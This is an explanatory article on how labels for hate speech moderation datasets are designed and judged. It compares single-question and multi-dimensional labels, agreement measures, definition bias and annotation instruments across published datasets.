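# One question or several: how labels for content moderation datasets are designed, priced and judged

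## What a moderation label records and why most datasets ask one question

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a set of rules and acting on the posts that break them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so they rely on classifiers, programs that assign each post a category or a score, supported by human reviewers. A classifier learns from a labelled dataset, a collection of examples that people have already sorted into categories. The category attached to each example is its label. The datasets discussed here mostly concern hate speech, roughly speech that attacks people for belonging to a group.

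The examples may be tweets, forum posts, memes or paragraphs from websites. Here, "comment" means any of these, and "annotator" means anyone who labels them.

### From raw comments to a tested classifier

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) followed the usual steps in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They started with a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, searched Twitter for tweets containing them, and downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users who had posted those tweets. From the resulting 85.4 million tweets, they drew a random sample of 25,000 that contained a term from the list. At least three workers on CrowdFlower, a site where people do short online tasks for small sums, read each tweet and chose a category for it. The researchers merged the answers into one label per tweet and dropped the tweets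 on which no category had a majority, which left 24,802.

The researchers then trained several kinds of classifier on part of the labelled tweets and tested them on tweets held back from training. For hate speech, the best classifier had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61, meaning that 44% of the tweets it marked as hate speech carried that label, and it found 61% of the tweets labelled as hate speech.

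Many dataset builders start with a keyword search because hate speech is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day on Twitter and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, a random sample of 25,000 tweets would contain about seventy hateful ones, which is very little to train on. So dataset builders select for posts that are more likely to be hateful. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 73 used keyword searches.

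A classifier is trained on labels and then scored against them, so its results can depend heavily on them. In an early study, *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web*, Warner and Hirschberg (2012) had three annotators label 1,000 paragraphs as anti-semitic or not, and used the majority label. When they went over the results with the annotators, they found paragraphs that the annotators had missed and now thought were clear cases, so one of the two researchers corrected the labels. They then trained the same type of classifier on the same text with each set of labels. The best F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, was 0.14 with the original labels and 0.63 with the corrected ones. Some of the gain may have come from one person's judgement being easier to imitate than three people's, rather than from more accurate labels, and the scores alone don't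 show how much.

### Two ways of asking

The instrument is everything an annotator sees, including the definition, the question, the answer options and the screen layout. In the instrument Davidson and colleagues used, annotators read a definition of hate speech and a paragraph explaining it, then sorted each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told them to pay attention to context and warned that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

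Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used a much longer questionnaire to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which they describe in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. Annotators mark which groups a comment is about and answer up to ten questions, on topics such as insult, dehumanisation and calls for violence. The tenth question is whether the comment is hate speech. A statistical model turns the answers into a single score on a continuous scale.

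The Davidson instrument offers three options, but it produces a single-question label because annotators choose the final category directly. The annotator has to notice the insult, work out whom it targets, guess at the intent and weigh all of that, but records only the result. A multi-dimensional label is a set of answers about separate features of the comment. The annotator records each answer, and the researcher combines them using a rule that other people can read and change. Kennedy and colleagues point out that when two annotators disagree about a yes-or-no label, nobody can tell which element of the definition they disagree about.

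### Majority vote and agreement

Suppose three annotators answer "Is this hate speech?" about one comment, and two say yes and one says no. Under majority vote, the comment is labeled hate speech. A comment with three yeses gets the same label, and users of the dataset cannot tell the two apart unless its builders also release the individual answers. In the Davidson data, majorities called 5% of tweets hate speech, but annotators did so unanimously for only 1.3%, so about three quarters of the hate speech labels came from split votes.

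Datasets differ in how they handle items that the annotators' vote doesn't settle. Davidson and colleagues left such tweets out, which makes their dataset a little easier to classify than the full set of tweets they collected. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) sent memes with serious disagreement to experts and discarded a meme if the experts disagreed too. For HatEval, a dataset of tweets about women and immigrants described in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) counted the crowd's majority as one vote and gave two experts a vote each. AfriHate, a 2025 dataset in fifteen African languages, has some comments with four annotators and therefore some ties, which its builders resolved in favour of "hate", according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026). *Explain the Flag* (2026) offers annotators "unsure" as an answer and provides variants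 of the test set, including one that leans towards hate speech in borderline cases and one that leans away from it. These are policy choices, and they affect the comments to which a moderation policy is hardest to apply.

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators give the same answer to the same comment. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question about each of ten comments. All three say no to six comments and yes to two. Of the remaining two comments, one gets two yeses and a no, and the other gets a yes and two noes. Every pair of annotators agrees on the eight unanimous comments, and one pair in three agrees on each split comment. The observed agreement is the average over all ten comments, which is 0.87.

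Some of that would happen by luck. Nine of the thirty answers are yes, so two annotators answering at random in those proportions would both say yes 9% of the time and both say no 49% of the time, and agree on 58% of comments without reading any of them. The usual correction, kappa, asks how much of the room above chance the annotators have filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.87 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.68

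A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would give. Kiela and colleagues report the same figure, 0.68, for Hateful Memes, after four hours of training per annotator and three pilot rounds, and call it "moderate". Warner and Hirschberg got 0.63.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. If nine comments get three noes each and the tenth gets one yes and two noes, annotators agree 93% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero because no other annotator agreed with the only yes. Raw percentages therefore need careful reading. Davidson and colleagues quote an agreement score of 92%, calculated by CrowdFlower, but the percentages they publish imply that annotators were unanimous on only about 66% of tweets. If every tweet had exactly three annotators, any two of them would have agreed about 77% of the time, and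 kappa would be a little under 0.5.

High agreement also does not make a label right. Three annotators who misread a question in the same way will agree perfectly, and Warner and Hirschberg later corrected some labels on which their annotators had agreed.

### How common the single question is

The table covers seven datasets from 2012 to 2026. One, from *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018), has 80,000 tweets sorted into four categories.

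| Dataset | Question put to the annotator | Categories | Annotators per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and Hirschberg, 2012 | Which of seven kinds of hate does the paragraph contain? | 7 offered, 2 used (anti-semitic or not) | 3 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither? | 3 | 3 or more |
| Founta and colleagues, 2018 | Abusive, hateful, normal or spam? | 4 | 5 |
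| HatEval, Basile and colleagues, 2019 | Hate speech against women or immigrants? If yes: individual or group target, aggressive or not? | 2, then 2 and 2 | At least 3, plus 2 experts |
| Hateful Memes, Kiela and colleagues, 2020 | Definitely hateful, not sure, or definitely not hateful? | 3 offered, 2 kept | 3 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| AfriHate, 2025, as described in *Beyond Majority Voting* | Abuse, hate or neutral? | 3 | 3 to 4 |
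| Tonneau and colleagues, 2026 | Hateful, offensive or neutral? If hateful: violent or not, and against whom? | 3, then follow-ups | 3 |

Several of these instruments collect more than the main category. But annotators usually answer the extra questions only if they answered yes to the main one, so a comment that gets a no has no recorded features.

Wang and colleagues counted 34 purely binary datasets among their 135. *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022) therefore overstates, taken literally, when it says that most datasets use a single binary label. In another 24, each comment gets one label out of three or more, which brings the total to 58, or 43%. A further 54 arrange their labels as a hierarchy, and 43 of those open with a yes-or-no question on which everything else depends. With those 43 included, one direct question settles the main category in 75% of the datasets.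 Only four datasets let annotators apply several labels freely from a flat list, and seven used parallel sets of labels, each for a different aspect of the comment.

### Why dataset builders ask one question

The simplest reason most datasets ask one question is that more questions take more effort to answer. Founta and colleagues wanted to minimise cost without lowering quality, and having five annotators label each of 80,000 tweets already required 400,000 judgements. Tonneau and colleagues collected 1.6 million labels. Asking ten questions per comment would not cost ten times as much, because the annotator reads the comment only once, but it does add clicks and thinking time. Workers who used the ten-question instrument took a median of 49 minutes to label 26 comments and answer some questions about themselves. Someone with a fixed budget has to choose between more answers about each comment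 and more comments, and classifiers benefit from more comments.

Annotators also tend to agree more when the task is simpler. Founta and colleagues began with seven labels: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. They showed each of 88 tweets that annotators had already marked as inappropriate to between ten and twenty people, who mostly disagreed about which kind of inappropriate content it was. The researchers then dropped cyberbullying, merged offensive and aggressive into abusive, and tried again with the remaining four labels. In a 300-tweet trial, at least four out of five annotators chose the same label for almost 70% of tweets, an improvement the researchers link to the simpler task. In the full dataset, the share was about 56%.

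This is fair evidence against making annotators choose among near-synonyms. That study's definitions of offensive and abusive language are both based on rude, impolite or hurtful words and profanity, and I doubt anyone could apply them consistently. It is weaker evidence against asking separately about distinct features, such as whether a comment insults someone and whether it calls for violence. We also can't learn much about hate speech in particular from the 56%, because more than four fifths of the final judgements were "normal" or "spam".

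*AHA-Memes* (2026) is a better test. Three trained annotators first decided whether each Arabic meme was hateful and then named the type of attack. The paper reports a kappa of 0.91 for the yes-or-no question and 0.75 for the type of attack. Agreement was lower on the second question, but that question applied only to memes labelled hateful, so the two figures come from different sets of memes.

A single label also suits the classifier, which ordinarily learns to predict one thing. The builder can train it on one column of answers and report one score. With several labels per comment, the builder has to either train a model with several outputs or choose and justify a rule for merging the labels. Bianchi and colleagues, who argue for several labels, grant that the single-label approach is "conceptually tidy" and tends to predict well.

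A single yes-or-no label also makes results easy to compare. In the public competition HatEval, 74 teams submitted 108 runs for the yes-or-no task and 70 for the finer one, which needed two scoring methods instead of one. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) pools sixteen datasets in four languages. Twelve were already binary, and the researchers made the other four binary by folding categories such as "offensive" into "hate", which the paper describes as a simplification. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled part of Hateful Memes along two dimensions, but they still accept a single label as appropriate for a technical benchmark that puts standardised evaluation first. Results can be less comparable than they look, however, because two datasets may define "hate" differently. In the survey by Wang and colleagues,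 23 of the 135 datasets had no reported definition.

The remaining argument for asking one question is that a platform either leaves a post up or takes it down, so the label may as well be yes or no. Kiela and colleagues, who worked at Facebook and used a definition close to the company's own rules, considered splitting posts into hateful, offensive and normal. They rejected the split because they thought it made the line between hateful and offensive "murky" and the resulting decision "less actionable".

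The point about action is somewhat convincing. If the rules treat offensive and harmless posts alike, a moderator gains nothing from a label that separates them. The point about murkiness is less convincing. An annotator with only two options still has to choose one for a crude but possibly harmless meme, and the dataset no longer shows that the choice was close. Classifiers also have trouble with offensive posts. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by predicted hatefulness were offensive but not hateful.

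The action is not always a yes-or-no choice either. Under its policy at the time, Twitter could also reduce a tweet's visibility without removing it. In the pipeline that Tonneau and colleagues simulated, the classifier only ranks tweets, so that human reviewers see the most likely violations first. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of that ranking, but no cut-off score separated hateful from harmless tweets well enough to act on automatically.

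## Defining the target: what a single question leaves undecided

The question "Is this hate speech?" has a right answer only after someone has defined hate speech. Of the 112 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues that report a definition, 71 use one from earlier work and 41 have their own. Even a written definition can leave a lot open, which annotators then settle for themselves, comment by comment, and the label doesn't record how they did so.

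### Five decisions inside one answer

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) draws on law and social science to list five things that a definition of hate speech should settle or deliberately leave open.

The first decision is which groups count as targets. Belgian law, for example, protects language groups but Dutch law does not, so classifiers that support the two legal systems need different labels.

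The definition should also specify whether it covers abuse of dominant groups, meaning groups that society's institutions generally favour. It can exclude such abuse, treat it like any other abuse, or count only severe cases, such as calls for violence.

The right label can also depend on who is speaking. People sometimes use a slur about their own group in order to reclaim it, and Khurana and colleagues would not call that hate speech. A chief executive who disparages female engineers can do more harm than a stranger who writes the same words. Annotators usually see only the text, so they often have to guess who wrote it or ignore the speaker's identity.

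The fourth criterion is the type of negative reference. Khurana and colleagues require the text to connect the abuse to the group through a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but under this criterion it is not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group. Adding a slur for that group would make it hate speech.

Last comes the likely consequence. They regard incitement to violence or hatred as standard, while incitement to discrimination and plain insult are optional extras.

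Khurana and colleagues applied these criteria to 20 English-language datasets. The table counts the datasets whose definition or stated focus settles each point.

| Criterion | Datasets that settle it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Which groups can be targets | 18 |
| Whether dominant groups count | 5 |
| Who is speaking | 0 |
| What kind of reference links the abuse to the group | 6 |
| Which consequences count | 13 |

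Suppose a builder has fixed the list of groups and requires an explicit reference to one of them. The builder still has to choose among three ways to treat dominant groups, at least two ways to treat the speaker (consider or ignore), and four combinations of the optional consequences. These choices produce at least 24 definitions, and the question "Is this hate speech?" doesn't specify which one to use.

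### One comment, two correct labels

Take an invented comment: "Women are hopeless at parking."

*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) reproduces HatEval's definition of hate speech, which covers "any communication that disparages a person or a group" because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. The comment disparages women for being women, so it is hate speech under this definition.

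Khurana and colleagues wrote a second definition as a worked example, for a platform that wants to find posts that may break Dutch law. After finding a post abusive, an annotator checks whether it targets a listed group, whether it refers to that group through a stereotype, characteristic or slur, whether it incites violence, hatred or discrimination, and whether it insults the group. Gender is on the list, but a comment that insults a gender group through a stereotype, without inciting any of these, is not hate speech under this definition, because in their reading of Dutch law a group insult doesn't count when the ground is gender.

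Two annotators could agree on every fact about this comment, give it opposite labels, and both be correct. If the comment said "Catholics" instead of "women", the answer would be yes under both definitions, provided the annotator took the remark as an insult. With "men", the answer may also depend on whether dominant groups count.

The construct is the concept that a dataset's builders want to measure. Definition bias is the systematic error that arises when the question, or the annotator's reading of it, covers more or less than the construct. If the platform in the Dutch example asked people only whether comments were hate speech, many would probably say yes to insults against women, and the labels would cover too much. Labels can also cover too little, as in Hateful Memes, where the label largely misses political intolerance.

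Hiring more annotators reduces random error, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but it doesn't reduce definition bias, because the annotators all err in the same direction. High agreement doesn't rule out definition bias either, since annotators who err in the same direction can still agree with each other.

### What a short definition does to annotators

The obvious remedy is to show annotators the definition. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, using German tweets about refugees from early 2016. They searched for ten hashtags that people can use insultingly and filtered the results to 541 tweets. Six researchers who knew the literature labelled the tweets, with two labelling each one. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure interpreted like kappa, was only 0.38.

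In the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 56 volunteers to one of two online surveys about the same 20 tweets. In one, 25 people saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition. Everyone answered three questions about each tweet: whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

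Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions. It was not consistently higher for people who had read the definition. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is harmless.

The definition changed some answers. People who didn't see it called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. People who saw it gave a figure of 32.6% on both questions, and their two answers differed in just 18 of 500 cases. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for banning but not for hate speech. Ross and colleagues conclude that participants had partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. Participants may instead have taken the question about banning to be about Twitter's rules, since the text above each tweet listed things that users may not do.

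Ross and colleagues calculated the share of people in each of the two groups who called each tweet hate speech. The two sets of shares had a correlation of 0.895, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the groups largely agreed on which tweets were worse, although individuals disagreed about which ones deserved the label. The researchers suggest predicting a degree of hatefulness instead of a yes or no.

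The exact figures are uncertain because the study used 20 tweets and 56 people, and the hashtag search probably brought in many borderline cases. The study is reasonable evidence that untrained people still label tweets differently after reading a paragraph of policy, but it did not test longer instructions.

### Relabelling under other definitions

Relabelling comments under different definitions is another way to see what a definition does. Korre (2025), in *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, did this with comments from three labelled collections: the Davidson tweets, Facebook posts labelled for aggression, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. American crowd workers judged them under one of five terms, each with its definition: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, or a catch-all that covered the other four. Korre ran five rounds for each term, with new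 comments in each round.

Agreement was generally low and varied from round to round. It was steadiest for the two broadest terms, toxicity and the catch-all, but alpha stayed below 0.5 even for these. When people judged tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected and labelled for hate speech, their agreement was steadier for toxicity than for hate.

Korre also trained a classifier on the original Davidson hate speech labels. On held-out tweets, it matched the original labels 82% of the time, the new toxicity labels 75% of the time, and the new hate labels only 64% of the time. The workers who gave the new hate labels had read Davidson and colleagues' own definition, so a second crowd with the same definition produced noticeably different labels. Some of the gap comes from differences between workers, who labelled different batches, and some from noise in the new labels. Korre cautions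 against preferring broad terms simply because they work better, since annotators and classifiers may then miss distinctions that a finer definition draws.

*Explain the Flag* reports a similar mismatch. When its annotators relabelled existing datasets using the project's definition of hate speech, agreement with the original labels was generally low. The paper attributes this to narrower definitions in the English and French datasets and a wider one in the Greek dataset, which covered offensive speech.

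Korre applied legal definitions of hate speech to 100 tweets that HatEval's annotators had labelled as hateful. Three people with training in criminal law, criminology and European law each judged whether every tweet was open to prosecution under the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. They needed about three hours to study the laws and seven to judge the tweets.

| Law | All three say prosecutable | Two of three | One of three | None | Average kappa between pairs |
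|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.42 |
| UK | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.43 |

Of the 100 tweets, at least two of the three experts found only 20 prosecutable in Greece, 25 in Italy and 19 in the UK, so a platform that used HatEval's labels to find illegal posts would flag far too many. The experts also disagreed a good deal. One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts saw no necessary racial motive, but the third judged it prosecutable after considering the date, the political climate and the allusion to the wall on the US–Mexico border. The laws did not specify how much of this background to consider. Three experts and 100 tweets are too few to rank the countries, but the disagreements show that people applying a legal text still have to decide some questions themselves.

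### Categories that share a name

A researcher who finds two datasets with a "hate speech" column may want to combine them. Fortuna and colleagues checked whether that makes sense for six English datasets. They represented the words of each message as a list of numbers, averaged the lists within each category, and measured the distances between the averages.

Hate speech in the Davidson data was close to that in HatEval but further from that in a 2016 dataset by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, whose guidelines also cover criticism of a minority without a well-founded argument and support for hashtags such as #BanIslam. Sexism in the Waseem and Hovy dataset was closer to general toxicity in the Wikipedia comments than to misogyny in a dataset devoted to it. Toxicity and aggression, both umbrella terms, were not close at all. Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective, scored higher at detecting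 hate speech on the Davidson data than on HatEval, and lowest on the Wikipedia comments. The researchers conclude that each dataset has "its own flavor of hate speech".

These distances depend on vocabulary, so they reflect the platform and the search terms as well as the definition. But the written guidelines themselves clearly differ, even in recent work. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) treats demeaning insults as typically hateful even when they are directed at an individual, whereas Khurana and colleagues require a link to a group.

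Two other 2026 papers seem to suggest that the choice of definition hardly matters. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label the same 600 online comments under four published definitions of hate speech. Switching definitions changed 2.9% to 5.0% of the labels, depending on the model, while merely rewording a definition changed 1.4% to 2.2%. For protest, switching definitions changed 39.5% to 47.1%. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares six definitions and human labels on 392 chatbot conversations. Any two of these sources disagreed about hate speech in at most 20 cases per 1,000.

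Both samples contained little to disagree about. Mamaev and colleagues drew their comments at random, and no model labelled more than 3.3% of them hateful under any definition. The conversations came from a test set that has no hate speech category. Harmless comments are harmless under every definition, so a sample full of them will make any two definitions look alike. The definition seems to matter much more among the comments that models did flag. Gemma 4, one of the three models, labelled between 0.3% and 2.8% of comments hateful depending on the definition, or about 2 to 17 comments. Rewording alone changed around ten of that model's labels, so part of this difference may come from wording.

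*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) points out that the earlier studies it reviews do not isolate the definition's effect on human annotators while keeping the texts, the screen and the people constant. Ross and colleagues compared giving annotators a definition with giving them none, and Korre compared several definitions but with changing groups of workers. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to rival definitions of hate speech and have them all label the same borderline comments.

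### Backing one question with a rulebook

Supporters of a single question can reply that all this is a reason to write better instructions. Annotators could still give one answer by following a detailed rulebook.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own opinions, and disagreement counts as information about what people believe. In prescriptive labelling, they all apply one set of rules, and disagreement counts as a sign that somebody has misapplied the rules or that the rules are unclear. A researcher who studies public attitudes needs descriptive labels, while a company that enforces a policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets do neither properly. They include the Davidson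 dataset because its annotators got a definition but had to judge matters such as intent for themselves.

Their experiment used 200 Davidson tweets on which the original annotators had split two to one. They randomly assigned 60 British crowd workers to three groups of 20, and each worker labelled every tweet as hateful or not.

- One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its kappa was 0.20.
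- Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. Its kappa was 0.78.
- The control group answered the same question about criteria, with a definition one sentence long. Its kappa was 0.15.

The control group's results confirm what Ross and colleagues found about short definitions. Its members also disagreed on much the same tweets as the people who gave their own opinions, which suggests that they too were giving their own opinions. The result for the detailed guidelines is impressive because the tweets had already divided annotators. It means that asking one question doesn't have to lead to low agreement.

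Rulebooks also have drawbacks. Annotators need time and often training to use them, and the guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long. No rulebook covers every comment, so annotators still have to use personal judgement. Somebody also has to choose whose view of hate speech the rules follow, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can exclude marginalised people. The lawyers' disagreements in Korre's study suggest that length alone is not enough to produce agreement either. Statutes are written for courts that can examine context, but annotators have to apply their guidelines to a few lines of text.

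A rulebook is not always appropriate. In *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Bhandari (2023) imagines a team that studies hatred of sexual minorities and wants a range of views. That team should ask for opinions and keep the definition loose. If it were building a moderation system, it should instead write precise rules with worked examples.

Even with a perfect rulebook, a single label discards information. Under the Dutch guidelines, a "no" can mean that the comment named no protected group, that it was too mild, or that it was an insult based on gender. Khurana and colleagues point out that if annotators record their answers to the individual questions instead, researchers can see the reason for each "no".

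Röttger and colleagues did not include a group that answered several questions, so their experiment can't show whether separate questions would produce as much agreement as a rulebook does.

### Choosing the dimensions is also defining

The other objection, which is correct, is that asking several questions doesn't remove the need to define hate speech either. Whoever picks the dimensions limits what can count towards hate speech, and whoever writes the rule for combining them settles the rest of the definition.

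Suppose an annotator records that the parking comment targets women, uses a stereotype, insults the group, and does not incite violence, hatred or discrimination. A rule that counts any insult to a listed group gives a yes, while the Dutch rule gives a no. The annotator's answers are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of the rules, which anyone can read.

A rule can use only the answers in the dataset. If annotators were never asked about the speaker, a later rule can't exempt people who reclaim a slur. The builder of a multi-dimensional dataset can therefore introduce definition bias by leaving out a question, and users may mistake the list of dimensions for a complete account of hate speech.

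Each dimension also needs its own definition. Khurana and colleagues compare "Throw tomatoes at them!" with "Gun them down!", both of which call for violence in some sense, and they note that group insults range from remarks about women's shoes to attacks on a people's morals. The figures from *AHA-Memes* suggest that narrower questions don't guarantee better agreement. Tonneau and colleagues report a higher kappa for whether a hateful tweet was violent (0.67 on average) than for the choice between hateful, offensive and neutral (0.50), but those figures too come from different sets of tweets.

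Separate answers help locate a disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that in HateXplain, a dataset with the labels hateful, offensive and normal, 42.6% of all disagreement between annotators is between hateful and offensive. Separate answers would show whether two annotators disagreed about whom a comment targeted or about whether it was an insult, and the dataset's builder could then supply context or rewrite a question. If they gave the same answers to both questions, they probably have different thresholds for how bad an insult must be to count as hateful.

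Separate answers also expose contradictions that a single toxicity column would hide. The instructions for the Wikipedia comments present insults, obscenity, threats and identity hate as types of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 301 comments labeled "insult" and 317 labeled "obscene" that were not labeled "toxic". Either the annotators had a narrower idea of toxicity than the instructions implied, or they made mistakes.

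*Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), which describes a corpus of comments on news reports in Malta, argues that annotation schemes should not include the label "hate speech", because the category is not clear-cut and seems to lie on a continuum of discriminatory discourse. Dropping the label keeps annotators from applying their own definitions of it, but a platform still needs a rule for where on the continuum to intervene.

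Such rules change. If Dutch law began to treat insults based on gender like other group insults, the owner of a dataset with separate answers could delete one exception from the rule, and the parking comment would change from no to yes without anyone rereading it. An owner with only one label per comment would have to send every abusive comment labelled "no" back to annotators, because the data would not show which ones insulted women.

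## Designing the questions: which dimensions, in what order, on how many screens

A dataset builder who asks about several dimensions has to decide how to word the questions, what order to put them in and how to arrange them on the screen. Survey respondents answer differently when the wording or order of the questions changes, and so do annotators. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, point out that few AI researchers have any training in collecting data, although survey methodology is a field devoted to it.

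### From eight levels to ten questions

Designing the questions for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus took a lot of work. Kennedy and colleagues started with a theory of what makes one comment more hateful than another, and set out eight levels of hatefulness.

| Level | Name | What the comment does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Genocide | Supports killing all or much of a protected group |
| 4 | Violence | Threatens or supports hurting members of the group |
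| 3 | Dehumanisation | Denies the group human qualities, for example by comparing it to insects |
| 2 | Hostility | Uses slurs, profanity or insults against the group |
| 1 | Bias | Shows prejudice against the group |
| 0 | Neutral | Mentions the group without harm |
| −1 | Supportive | Expresses respect, pride or solidarity |
| −2 | Counterspeech | Answers hate speech and tries to undermine it |

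They then read thousands of comments and chose ten examples for each level, with a range of targets, lengths and styles. When an example was ambiguous, they used it to sharpen the definitions. They also used the examples to identify which features separate one level from another, and wrote questions about those features.

The levels later changed. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which describes the finished dataset of 50,070 comments, lists seven levels. It drops "bias" and puts supportive speech furthest from hate, where counterspeech used to be. The scores of the examples published in 2020 suggest a reason for the swap. The supportive example scored −2.99, while the counterspeech example scored −0.82, which is close to neutral. Counterspeech can sound hostile because it argues with somebody.

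These are the ten questions in the order in which Kennedy and colleagues list them.

| Question | What the annotator judges | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sentiment | Tone of the comment | Strongly negative to strongly positive |
| 2. Respect | Respect for the group | Strongly disrespectful to strongly respectful |
| 3. Insult | "The comment is insulting" | Strongly disagree to strongly agree |
| 4. Humiliation | "The comment is humiliating" | Strongly disagree to strongly agree |
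| 5. Status | How the comment ranks the group | Strongly inferior to strongly superior |
| 6. Dehumanisation | "The comment dehumanises the group" | Strongly disagree to strongly agree |
| 7. Violence | "The comment calls for violence" | Strongly disagree to strongly agree |
| 8. Genocide | "The comment calls for killing many of the group" | Strongly disagree to strongly agree |
| 9. Attack or defence | Stance towards the group | Strongly defending to strongly attacking |
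| 10. Hate speech | Whether the comment fits a definition | Yes, no, unclear |

The questions differ in how extreme a comment has to be before annotators give a hateful answer. A mildly unpleasant comment will get "somewhat negative" on the first question, but only a very extreme one will get agreement on the eighth. This spread is deliberate, because the answers to ten questions about violence would separate threats from one another but would be the same for a sneer and a compliment.

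The instrument also leaves open some decisions that a definition of hate speech has to settle. Annotators can mark white people, men, Christians and heterosexuals as the group concerned, so users of the data can decide later whether abuse of dominant groups counts. But the instrument does not cover who is speaking, and the definition in the tenth question counts any slur aimed at a person, whether or not that person belongs to the group.

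Most of the questions refer to "the group(s) you previously identified", which is a problem when a comment mentions two groups. If an annotator marks both women and men for "Women drive far better than men", the comment calls one group superior and the other inferior, but the annotator can give only one answer about status. Repeating the questions for each group would fix this but lengthen an already long questionnaire.

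### The filter and the slur notes

Annotators first judge the sentiment of a comment, then whether it is directed at or about anyone on the basis of race, religion, nationality, gender, sexual orientation, age or disability. If they tick at least one of these, they choose the specific groups and answer the rest of the questions. If they tick none, they skip most of the questions. The paper is inconsistent about the tenth question. In the main text, annotators answer it for every comment, but in a note to the list of questions, those who tick none skip it too.

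A filter makes sense here because annotators can't judge whether a comment dehumanises a group it doesn't mention. It also saves time. Kennedy and colleagues expected about 18 of the 26 comments in a typical batch to involve a group, so annotators would have fewer questions to answer on the other eight or so.

It also gives annotators a way to finish early. Every batch contained at least six comments that the researchers had chosen because they were about a group. Annotators most often found a group in about 19 of the 26 comments, but there was a second peak at one comment. A person who ticks a group once, sees the screen fill with questions and never ticks one again would produce this result. Kennedy and colleagues don't establish that this happened, and some of these people may have clicked at random. They removed annotators who found a group in fewer than 20% of comments or whose answers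 were too erratic or too uniform, which excluded 24% of the 11,143 annotators.

Another way to reduce the temptation would be to ask the group question about all 26 comments first, before annotators learn what a "yes" leads to. Annotators would then have to read many of the comments twice.

The researchers also built a dictionary of slurs, including obscure and coded ones. The annotation screen underlined these words, and hovering over one showed a note that it might be a slur against a particular group. This should reduce disagreements that arise only because one annotator knows a word and another doesn't. The underlining could also push annotators towards harsher answers, even when the speaker is quoting or reclaiming the word. Kennedy and colleagues report no comparison with unmarked comments, so the size of either effect is unknown.

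### Not Just Hate: six labels and trained students

Bianchi and colleagues designed a very different instrument for Not Just Hate, a dataset of 40,136 tweets about immigration from the US and the UK. They wanted to separate incivility, which is rude or offensive, from intolerance, which threatens values such as equality and freedom. Incivility has four labels (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and intolerance has two (discrimination and hostility). Each label either applies to a tweet or doesn't, and a tweet can have several. One published example, which complains about "dead liberal voters and illegals", has five of the six labels.

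Ten undergraduates in Liverpool and Syracuse did the labelling. They trained on the guidelines until their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.68 for two weeks in a row, and the researchers then checked it monthly. The students labelled tweets individually, then met to settle each disagreement by discussion under expert supervision.

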